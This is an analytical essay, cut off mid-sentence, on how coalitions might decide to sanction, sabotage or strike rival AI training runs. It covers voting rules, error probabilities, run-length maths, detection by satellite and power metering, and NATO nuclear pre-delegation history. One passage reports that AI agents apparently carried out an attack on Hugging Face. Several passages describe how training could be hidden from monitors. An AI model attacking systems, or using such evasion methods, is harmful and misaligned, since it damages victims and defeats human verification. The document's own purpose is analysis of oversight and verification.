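# How a coalition decides to act against an AI project: consensus, votes, delegated authority and automatic triggers

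## Four ways a coalition can decide to act

Researchers who study the risks of very powerful AI have proposed that states restrain dangerous AI projects together and put pressure on any state that refuses to stop. States that agree to do this, by treaty or informally, form a coalition. The pressure they apply, from trade sanctions up to military strikes, is called joint coercion. A coalition needs a rule for turning several governments' opinions into one decision. Alliances and treaty bodies have faced this problem for decades in decisions about nuclear strikes, oil shortages and weapons inspections, and most of their solutions are of four kinds: unanimity, weighted voting, delegated authority and automatic triggers.

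Suppose five allied states have agreed that nobody may train an AI system above a certain level of capability, and their intelligence services now report that a rival has begun a forbidden training run. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips in a data centre process enormous quantities of text and other data, and adjust an AI model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model performs well. This can take weeks or months. The finished weights are a file that the developer can copy and move, so the allies would much rather stop the run than deal with the finished model.

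The mildest option is to impose sanctions on the rival's companies and banks. An embargo on AI chips is more severe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, judge the supply chains for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. But an embargo mostly hurts the next project, since the chips for the present run are already installed. Cyber sabotage can reach the run itself, for instance by corrupting the training data or shutting down the cooling, and missiles can destroy the data centre. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, thought that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and called bombing the most dangerous course. His report on how the United States might respond to a Chinese lead is summarised in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development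 of AGI*.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will do such things. The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that builds it may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Either way, other states have reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a state that expects this has reason not to start. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The responses it describes escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, in dire circumstances, wider hostilities.

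MAIM relies on pre-emption, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everybody can see. This difference matters for decision rules because somebody has to judge that a project is dangerous while it is still unfinished. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one red line that would justify disruption, a "recursion" in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human direction. They also accept that a threat can work when its exact threshold is vague. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues had objected that states might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. That may be right, but MAIM still carries the danger, and how often states attack too early depends partly on who has to agree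 before anyone attacks.

In the basic version of MAIM, rivals don't have to agree with each other before one of them acts. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if "any" rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. They also mention a collective form, a joint off-switch, as one way to make the standoff more stable. The states sharing that switch would need a rule for when to use it.

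### The rules

Under unanimity, or consensus, a decision stands only if no member objects, so each of the five allies holds a veto. NATO (2023) says it has made all its decisions by consensus since 1949 and does not vote. Its founding treaty does not mention the practice. It expressly requires unanimous agreement only for inviting new members, as Leo Michel explains in a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI (2024).

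Consensus of this kind is somewhat weaker than a unanimous "yes". NATO governments do not have to vote for a war, but one that opposes it must object openly. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* gives the example of Greece in 1999, which disliked the plan to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo but chose not to object. According to FOI, polls showed 95 per cent of the Greek public against the intervention, and Greece could accept the decision partly because joining a consensus carries no hard obligation to take part. Greece stayed out of the combat missions.

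NATO often uses the silence procedure for written decisions. The Secretary General or a committee chair circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the proposal passes unless a member objects in writing before then. An objection normally sends the text back to committee. A reluctant government can let a proposal pass without explicitly approving it, but any one member can still block it by objecting.

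How long consensus takes depends mostly on how much governments already agree. FOI recounts that the allies invoked their mutual-defence clause for the first time less than 24 hours after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In February 2003 Türkiye, which felt threatened by Iraq, asked for plans for its own defence. France, Germany and Belgium objected, and the standoff lasted several days. It ended when Belgium and Germany agreed to move the request to a committee on which France did not sit, and that committee quickly approved it by consensus.

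Weighted voting gives members votes in proportion to something they hold or contribute, such as money or chip production, and a proposal passes if it wins a set share of the votes, called the quota. Suppose the five allies hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes, and the quota is 60. The other four can outvote the largest member only if they all vote together, because their votes total exactly 60. If the quota is 61, the largest member has a veto. That one-point change therefore matters more to the largest member than several extra votes would, and negotiators can be expected to fight over both the quota and the weights.

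In a reverse vote, action goes ahead unless a stated majority votes to stop it, so objectors have to win that majority. As in the silence procedure, doing nothing counts as consent, but a single objector cannot block action as they could under that procedure.

Under delegated authority, the members let an official, a commander or a smaller body decide within set limits. It is called pre-delegation when they grant this authority before a crisis and it can be used without asking them again. The five allies might let a joint cyber command disrupt a forbidden run on its own judgement but keep decisions about missile strikes for themselves.

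An automatic trigger removes the decision to act. The members agree in advance on a condition and a response. For example, they might agree that if a training run exceeds a stated amount of computing power, chip exports to the rival stop within two days. Someone must still find that the condition has been met, either by judgement or by reading an instrument that people chose, and a member that wants to prevent the response will dispute that finding.

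Under any of these arrangements, a coalition has to settle who establishes the facts, who authorises action, who chooses the means and who can call a halt. It can use a different procedure for each decision, and for each kind of action. For example, it could leave the facts to a technical panel, start sanctions automatically on the panel's finding, require a weighted vote for sabotage and keep unanimity for strikes. The power to halt is easy to overlook. If five governments must all agree both to begin a campaign and to end it, any one of them can prevent it from starting or keep it going. A coalition could use a reverse vote to stop a campaign that a commander has begun under delegated authority.

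Fears of entrapment and abandonment shape what governments will accept. Entrapment means being drawn by allies or prior commitments into a conflict that a government would not have chosen. Abandonment means being left without the help that allies had promised. A veto protects a member against entrapment but exposes it to abandonment, because every ally has a veto too. The evidence on whether fast rules drag allies into unwanted wars is disputed.

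### Two kinds of error among five members

The rules also differ in the mistakes they produce, which can be false alarms (acting against a harmless project) or missed alarms (failing to act against a dangerous one). Suppose each of the five members studies the evidence independently, judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time whether the project is dangerous or harmless, and votes accordingly.

If any one member may act, the coalition leaves a harmless project alone only when all five read it correctly, and it misses a dangerous one only when all five are wrong:

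False alarm: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 1 − 0.328 = 0.672, or 67%

Missed alarm: 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.03%

Under unanimity the two figures swap. All five must misread a harmless project before the coalition attacks it (0.03%), while a single misreading is enough to save a dangerous one (67%). Under simple majority an error of either kind needs at least three members to be wrong together:

(10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²) + (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.058, or 5.8%

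The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three, or which four, of the five members are wrong. The same sums for every possible threshold give this picture:

| Votes needed to act | False alarms (harmless projects) | Missed alarms (dangerous projects) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (any one may act) | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 (simple majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
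| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 67% |

If the coalition delegates the decision to a single member, or to a commander who reads the evidence equally well, both error rates are 20 per cent. The same is true of an automatic trigger that depends on one indicator of the same quality. Both methods are faster than a majority vote, but on these numbers their error rates are more than three times as high, unless the delegate or the instrument is better than the average member.

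A reverse vote gives the same results as an ordinary majority vote when everybody votes, but the results can differ when some members are undecided. If two of the five members abstain and three votes are still required, the remaining three must all favour action in an ordinary vote. The coalition then misses 49 per cent of dangerous projects (1 − 0.8³) and attacks under 1 per cent of harmless ones (0.2³). In a reverse vote, the remaining three must all oppose action to stop it, so the coalition misses under 1 per cent of dangerous projects and attacks 49 per cent of harmless ones. Governments that have had only a few days to examine technical intelligence may well be undecided, so the choice of default could matter more than the size of the majority.

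The first row of the table is the basic version of MAIM, in which any one state is free to act alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) studied the same structure in general terms in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. Each of N agents estimates the value of an initiative, with a random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the initiative is actually harmful and each agent has a probability p of mistaking it for beneficial, the probability that at least one agent goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, it reaches about 50 per cent with only four agents. This can happen without bad motives or a bias towards action, because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome and tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

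When any one member can veto an initiative, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify, the group is biased towards not acting. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as formally the same problem as the bias towards acting that arises when any one member can act alone. One of their remedies is to let a single member decide, even one chosen arbitrarily (the tallest, in their example). This removes the group's bias in either case and leaves only that member's own errors.

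The best rule in the table for a coalition depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how many alerts are real. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts concern dangerous projects. If any one member can act alone, the coalition attacks all 10 and about 60 harmless projects. If it decides by majority vote, it attacks nine of the 10 and about five harmless ones, so roughly a third of its attacks are mistakes. If it requires unanimity, it attacks three of the 10 and almost never a harmless one. The majority rule's error rate may be tolerable for sanctions, because a coalition can lift them. It probably isn't tolerable for missile strikes on a nuclear-armed rival, but unanimity fails at its purpose because it lets seven of the 10 dangerous projects run to completion.

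### Shared intelligence and strategic votes

These calculations assume that the members' errors are independent. Allies' errors will not be, because allies share intelligence and often one large service supplies most of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why secret or separate voting does not make their errors independent. Voters who never influence each other still tend to be right or wrong together if they rely on the same witness.

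Suppose that in half of all cases the five allies rely entirely on one shared report, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and that in the other half they judge independently. Unanimity then produces false alarms in 10 per cent of harmless cases (half of 20 per cent, plus almost nothing), compared with 0.03 per cent if the allies always judge independently. The error rate under majority rule rises from 5.8 to about 13 per cent. If the allies always rely on one report, five signatures provide no more evidence than one, so every rule in the table gives 20 per cent for both errors.

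Deception can make a majority vote less reliable than one member's judgement. People who are usually right can still be wrong more often than not when the evidence is misleading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a rival that hides a training run is trying to create such a case. If each member reads a well-disguised project correctly only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five gets it wrong 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for one member alone. Pressure can also make votes unreliable. *When Consensus Acquits*, a formal analysis of courts in which some judges may be captured, concludes that unanimity is the result such a court can no longer trust, because captured and honest judges are hardest to tell apart when they all agree. A small ally that depends on a large one for its defence is not captured in the way such a judge is, but its "yes" should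 also be treated as weaker evidence.

Members may also vote against their own reading of the evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. In its model, this rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and adding jurors can raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

The same reasoning applies to the five allies. Suppose that danger and harmlessness are initially equally likely and that the members consider the two errors equally bad. Suppose also that one member's reading indicates a harmless project. Under unanimity, its vote matters only if the other four have all voted to act, because otherwise someone else has already blocked the action. If those four voted according to their readings, four readings indicate danger and only one indicates harmlessness. Each reading is four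 times as likely to be right as wrong (0.8 ÷ 0.2). One reading on each side cancels out, and the remaining three make danger 4³ = 64 times as likely as harmlessness. The member concludes that it has probably misread the evidence and votes to act.

If everyone reasoned like this, a "yes" would carry no information and there would be no cause to defer to it. The stable outcome lies in between. Let s be the probability that a member with a "harmless" reading votes to act all the same. Each member then votes to act with probability 0.8 + 0.2s when the project is dangerous and 0.2 + 0.8s when it is harmless. The member is indifferent between its two votes when the other four votes for action exactly offset its own reading:

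((0.8 + 0.2s) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8s))⁴ = 4, which gives s ≈ 0.56

False alarm: (0.2 + 0.8s)⁵ ≈ 0.644⁵ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Missed alarm: 1 − (0.8 + 0.2s)⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.911⁵ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

Both figures are worse than the 5.8 per cent of a simple majority, and with twelve members the false alarm rate rises to about 14 per cent. Majority voting avoids the problem here because a member's vote matters only when the other four are split two against two, and its own reading is then the best guide it has.

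In the laboratory, real voters reason this way to a fair extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people on a jury-like task. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts, although the group verdicts differed from its predictions. The model gives all jurors the same goal, but governments can have other motives. An ally within range of the rival's missiles may veto a strike that it privately thinks justified, which pushes unanimity back towards missed alarms.

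Allies, like jurors, talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to the earlier models and defends the unanimity rule on that basis. Both additions fit an alliance fairly well. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) presents the exchange of views and information as the stage before every agreement, and a blocked proposal can come back in a new form, much as a hung jury leads to a new trial. However, Feddersen remarked in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that a unanimity rule does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. The chance to try again is a less certain benefit for a coalition than discussion, because the rival's chips keep running while the allies redraft their proposal.

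## How much warning a rival's training run gives

The time the allies have for redrafting depends on how long the run lasts and how much of it has passed before they start to talk. Intelligence services first have to notice the run (detection) and then establish who is behind it and whether it breaks the agreed limit (attribution). Once the allies have decided, a cyber unit or an air force needs time to get an operation ready (preparation). The rest of the run is available for deliberation:

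Time to deliberate = length of run − detection − attribution − preparation

The coalition's warning time runs from the first credible sign of the project to the last moment at which action could still stop it. Attribution and preparation take up part of that time, and the coalition has to decide in what is left, whichever decision rule it uses. If attribution and preparation need more than the whole warning time, the rival finishes its model before the coalition can act, even if the members agree within the hour.

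### How long a run takes

The length of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it needs divided by the number its chips perform each second. Nvidia's H100, the chip researchers commonly use as a unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so the estimate here assumes 40 per cent of that rate, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip.

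As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a single model was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On 100,000 chips such a run takes:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or 145 days

Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes 60 days, attribution 20 and preparation 14. These add up to 94 days, which leaves the allies 51 days to deliberate during a 145-day run. If the rival uses 200,000 chips, the run takes only 72 days and ends 22 days before the allies could act, even if they spent no time deliberating. At about 154,000 chips, the run takes 94 days and leaves no time to deliberate.

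| Operations in the run | Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Length of run | Time left after lags of 94 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 3 days | −91 days |
| 10²⁴ | 100,000 | 7 hours | −94 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 145 days | 51 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 72 days | −22 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 million | 13 days | −81 days |

One draft treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size would end before any coalition could deliberate, so a coalition would have to prevent such runs or find them afterwards.

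SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis already has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Developers normally use a bigger site to train a bigger model, though, and a run five times as large would occupy Colossus 2 for 65 days. Epoch AI also estimates, from 38 large language models, that the training time of frontier systems has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, probably in about 2027, because a developer that starts later can overtake a slower run by using better chips and methods. A nine-month run would leave the five allies about 180 days. But a state that expects sabotage has a reason to ignore the economics and pay for more chips to finish sooner.

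The formula also assumes that the coalition can wait until the last day, which is optimistic. Developers save copies of a model during training. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives one author's views, points out that developers can restart or go back to the last good copy after sabotage. Corrupting the run on day 140 might therefore delay the rival by a few days. Destroying the chips would delay it for longer, but by then the rival may have moved a nearly finished copy elsewhere.

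Preparation time is the easiest to shorten, because members can order plans and cyber tools long before they know whether they will use them. Even with everything ready in advance, the 200,000-chip run ends eight days too early. If the coalition also halves its detection time to 30 days, it has 22 days to deliberate.

### Signs before the run starts

If the allies learn of a project before training begins, the detection term becomes negative and the budget grows. A large data centre takes months or years to build, and commercial satellites photograph the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst using images with a resolution of 50 centimetres can identify large flat-roofed halls, substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with wide circular fans. Images taken over time show how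 fast a site is growing and allow a broad estimate of its capacity. The report's case studies, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and at xAI's Colossus in Memphis, found discrepancies between company announcements and the images.

Bigger projects should also give longer notice. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* offers a best guess that every tenfold increase in computing power adds around a year to the lead time. That estimate applies most directly to a developer's whole stock of chips, and only loosely to a single training run.

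However, satellite images can't show the chips inside a building or what they are doing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions can look the same from above as one used to train a forbidden model, and the operator can switch between the two uses without changing the building. So although the allies get years of notice about construction, they learn mainly that a rival will soon be able to break the limit. They can use those years to plan and agree on a decision rule, but they can't attribute a violation to the rival until they have evidence about the run itself.

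Chip purchases are ambiguous in the same way. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. Seeing few purchases can also mislead officials. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that cost much less to build than comparable American ones.

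A rival might also hide the site. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite imagery can easily reveal undeclared data centres, and that building a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long as building a standard one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more cautious. They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts of power, or roughly 10,000 H100s. An automated classifier found every data centre above that limit in its test but missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10,000 figure rests on one open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

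Those limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

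A hidden site also needs electricity, about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate power on that scale, so a covert supply may be possible. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed site could support training on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Large runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is very hard to do underwater and might reveal the site. Maintenance is much easier in mines and excavated caverns.

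A smaller hidden site takes longer to finish a training run. With 10,000 chips, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take almost four years, far longer than Epoch AI thinks a run can last and still make economic sense. With 100,000 chips it would take 145 days, and the allies might notice nothing in that time. The 10,000-chip site could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in three days.

### Signs of the run itself

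A large training run makes the whole site's power consumption pulse about once a second. The chips work in step, drawing a lot of power while they compute for a fraction of a second, then less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could distinguish this pulse from the irregular load of inference, in which a finished model answers users.

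The pulse drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or a connection gets congested. A test for one fixed frequency therefore loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a tracking method from passive sonar that follows the drift. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

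The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the run. Only one, an extreme variation in how much work the chips do in each cycle, defeated the tracker. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. If that held for a large run, the 72-day run on 200,000 chips would take roughly 140 to 265 days, giving the coalition more time.

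The evidence is limited because the power data came from a simulation and other loads with a similar cycle can also set off the detector. The meter must also be installed at the site, either with the host state's consent or covertly. With meters in place and a detection time of one day, the allies would have 37 days to deliberate about the 72-day run. A 13-day run would still leave them no time to deliberate unless attribution and preparation together took less than 12 days.

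Even a small false-alarm rate would keep the attribution teams busy. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If inspectors ran the day-long test at all of them every day, they could expect a false alarm about every two days.

Without access to the site, the coalition depends on spies and hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think one previously unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack or in iPhones would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that rivals probably have high visibility into each other's projects now, but that this may change. They argue that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only while visibility remains high. The standoff also largely depends on AI projects having security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let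 foreign governments look in. A state training a forbidden model would try hard to keep those governments out too.

### Two incidents in 2026

Two recent incidents give real lags to compare with the illustrative ones. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. An intrusion into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place in June, but Australia did not receive a report of it until September.

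OpenAI needed a week even though it could search its own systems. A foreign intelligence service would have much less to go on, so the assumed 20 days for attribution does not look excessive. The Medicare case raises a problem that the formula leaves out, which is that whoever learns of an incident may not tell the others at once. The gap in that case was at least 63 days, counting from the last day of June to the first of September, and a delay of that length between allies would use up the 51 days in the example. It is unclear from the dates how much of the gap came before anyone discovered the intrusion.

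Neither case measures how long it takes to detect a state's secret training run. The victim of an intrusion can notice the damage and complain, but a training run need not disturb anyone outside the project. A state that breaks an agreement would also be hiding its project, whereas OpenAI had no evident reason to hide its agents' activity from itself. On the other hand, intelligence agencies may watch a suspected site for years, and neither incident tests that kind of surveillance. The cases suggest that attribution and reporting can take weeks or months even when the intrusion is over quickly, but they provide no basis for the 60 days of detection.

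### The dispute over MAIM's red line

Arnold's essay makes four objections to MAIM's reliance on observation. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. Progress may come in bursts too fast for espionage and inspection. The work is spread over many companies and sites. And espionage is provocative, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can also steal the methods behind it.

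Speed is the most serious problem for a coalition because it affects how members treat uncertain evidence. According to AI Frontiers, a fearful government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack at once, and it knows that its rival faces the same choice. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first. Coalition members can save time by shortening attribution, which risks more false alarms, or by shortening deliberation, which means some governments will have to accept a decision they have barely examined.

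MIRI's essay sets out seven conditions that a threat must meet to deter a rival:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. Others can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They are credibly able to carry out the threat.
5. They are credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

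The first three concern the red line, which the essay considers the main weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a recursion, when AI systems design their own successors. MIRI's author considers this the latest point at which a state could react. Permitted uses, such as writing software automatically, are a short step from a decisive advantage over rivals. A rival can also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Drawing the line at the capabilities that make a recursion possible does not solve the problem, because even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

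MIRI's author also sees a circular argument in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But if a state cannot see whether its rival has crossed the line, its threat to punish a crossing is weak, and it needs the inspections to make the threat work. MIRI's author would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other states could observe months or years before training starts. Many harmless projects would also cross that line, and the author accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

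Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, rather than the days or weeks that one critic, David Abecassis, thought possible. If it did prove too fast, they argue, inspections and other transparency measures would still help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. They also defend vague lines by pointing to nuclear deterrence. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by bringing down the power grid. Talks between states can clarify a vague line over time, and if talks fail, mild sabotage can serve as a warning.

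"Months to years" includes both recursions that leave a coalition time to deliberate and ones that don't. With lags of 94 days, a recursion that takes three months leaves no time, and one that takes a year leaves about 270 days. The defence of ambiguity is also more convincing for one state than for a coalition. A single government can decide privately what its vague threat covers, but five governments that have left the line vague must agree on its meaning after the alarm, which uses up days they need for deciding what to do. They could agree on the meaning beforehand without telling the rival, but then every member has to keep the secret.

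### Later training, better methods and automated research

The run lengths above describe pre-training, which produces a general model. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. MIRI's essay warns that models can gain considerable abilities at this stage, in ways developers do not fully foresee. A rival could therefore complete a permitted pre-training run, or steal a finished model, and then cross the line with much less computing. One draft treaty limits this later training to 10²³ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. 10,000 chips would perform that many in about seven hours.

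Reinforcement learning may also be harder to detect with a power meter, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which resembles inference. Kimpson and colleagues claim success only for training in which the chips work in step. But if the dangerous ability appears only after months of reinforcement learning, and the allies noticed the pre-training, they can count both periods as warning.

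Better algorithms shorten the training run needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the computation required by a factor of about three a year, with a plausible range of two to six. At three, the 145-day run on 100,000 chips would take 48 days after one year and 16 days after two. After three years, a site with 10,000 chips, close to the limit of satellite detection, could do the same work in 54 days instead of almost four years. Developers have so far used such gains to build stronger models rather than to finish sooner, so the longest runs have kept getting longer. That does not help a coalition whose red line is a fixed level of capability, because a rival could still reach that level with a shorter run or a smaller site. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

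Automated research would leave a coalition even less time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer copying one AI researcher 10,000 times, with each copy working 100 times as fast as a human. They suggest that even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, lags of 94 days would correspond to about two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. There may also be no single training run to stop, because the copies can carry out many smaller experiments, and running them is inference rather than training.

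Governments also find it hard to judge how far such a project has got. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They see a particular danger of miscalculation when policymakers must decide quickly while handling huge streams of AI-generated data.

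AI could also shorten the coalition's own delays. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site's code and commands and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets. That might cut the time needed for detection and attribution from weeks to days. Deliberation would speed up less, since ministers still have to consult each other and, in some countries, their parliaments. If a run lasts less than two weeks, the allies will probably have to do most of their deliberating before it starts, including deciding what evidence they will accept and who may act on it.

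## Who could order NATO's nuclear weapons and missile interceptors

Since the 1950s NATO's members have had to settle in advance who may act, and on what evidence, in emergencies that leave only minutes to decide. The United States owned nearly all of NATO's nuclear weapons. A Soviet surprise attack might kill the president or cut his communications before he could order their use, so he had to decide beforehand whether anyone else could give the order. His decision mattered to the allies because many of the weapons were based on their territory and Soviet retaliation would land there.

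### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. In May 1957 he approved guidelines for a wider authorisation, and officials spent more than two years turning them into instructions for senior commanders.

Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, lists four kinds of attack that the instructions covered: a missile launch against the United States from a submarine, an air or missile attack on a major American force, a major assault by "Sino-Soviet" troops on an area abroad where such a force was stationed, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The instructions did not cover minor clashes.

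What a commander could then do depended on the target. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Lyndon Johnson, who had kept them almost unchanged. The National Security Archive gives their main limits:

| Situation | Duty to consult the president | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or submarines about to fire on the United States | None | Those bombers and submarines, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
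| Soviet attack on American forces overseas | Every effort that did not endanger the command | The attacking forces, but not automatically Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Every effort that did not endanger the command | Soviet territory, on the order of the head of Strategic Air Command |

The authority also lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb) describes an early draft that limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately.

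The instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas, so if Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed those forces in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this but, in Burr's account, accepted it because he did not expect Soviet leaders to make a decision that would destroy their own country.

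He worried more about careless wording, so he tightened the drafts himself to ensure that no commander would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also insisted that commanders could not pass it down without his specific approval. Only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

The United States also kept the instructions secret from its allies. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned in 1958 that they were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict the weapons or even expel American forces. Canada had particular reason to object, because it had negotiated an agreement that the US Air Force would get high-level Canadian approval before firing nuclear air-defence missiles over Canadian territory. The National Security Archive (2005) notes that the secret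 instructions effectively cancelled that agreement in a crisis. Canadian officials had found out by 1965, when the two governments approved matching authorisations for the head of their joint air defence command. He could use the weapons on his own authority in "emergency circumstances", and in other cases the president and the prime minister would consult first.

Britain had a better promise from the United States. From 1952 the two governments said publicly that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a "joint decision", though one made "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Later presidents confirmed more detailed understandings in secret, partly so that other allies would not ask for the same. An American official, Richard Breithut, guessed in 1958 that the British feared the United States might fail to defend them in time, or might draw them into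 a war it had started.

American commanders did have orders to respect such promises. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* instructs him to comply with any applicable agreements before retaliating from friendly territory. But Britain's agreement depended on circumstances, and Canada's turned out to have an exception for emergencies, the only situations in which a commander would act alone.

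### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and nobody must ever use them otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. Requiring a second person's approval makes wrongful use less likely, but that person may be dead or out of contact when the order is needed. Letting backup commanders act alone solves that problem, but it increases the number of people who could make a terrible mistake.

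Invented numbers can illustrate how steep the trade-off is. Suppose each person with a say can act in time in 90 per cent of real emergencies and would wrongly approve the use of nuclear weapons in 1 per cent of false alarms, and that these failures are independent.

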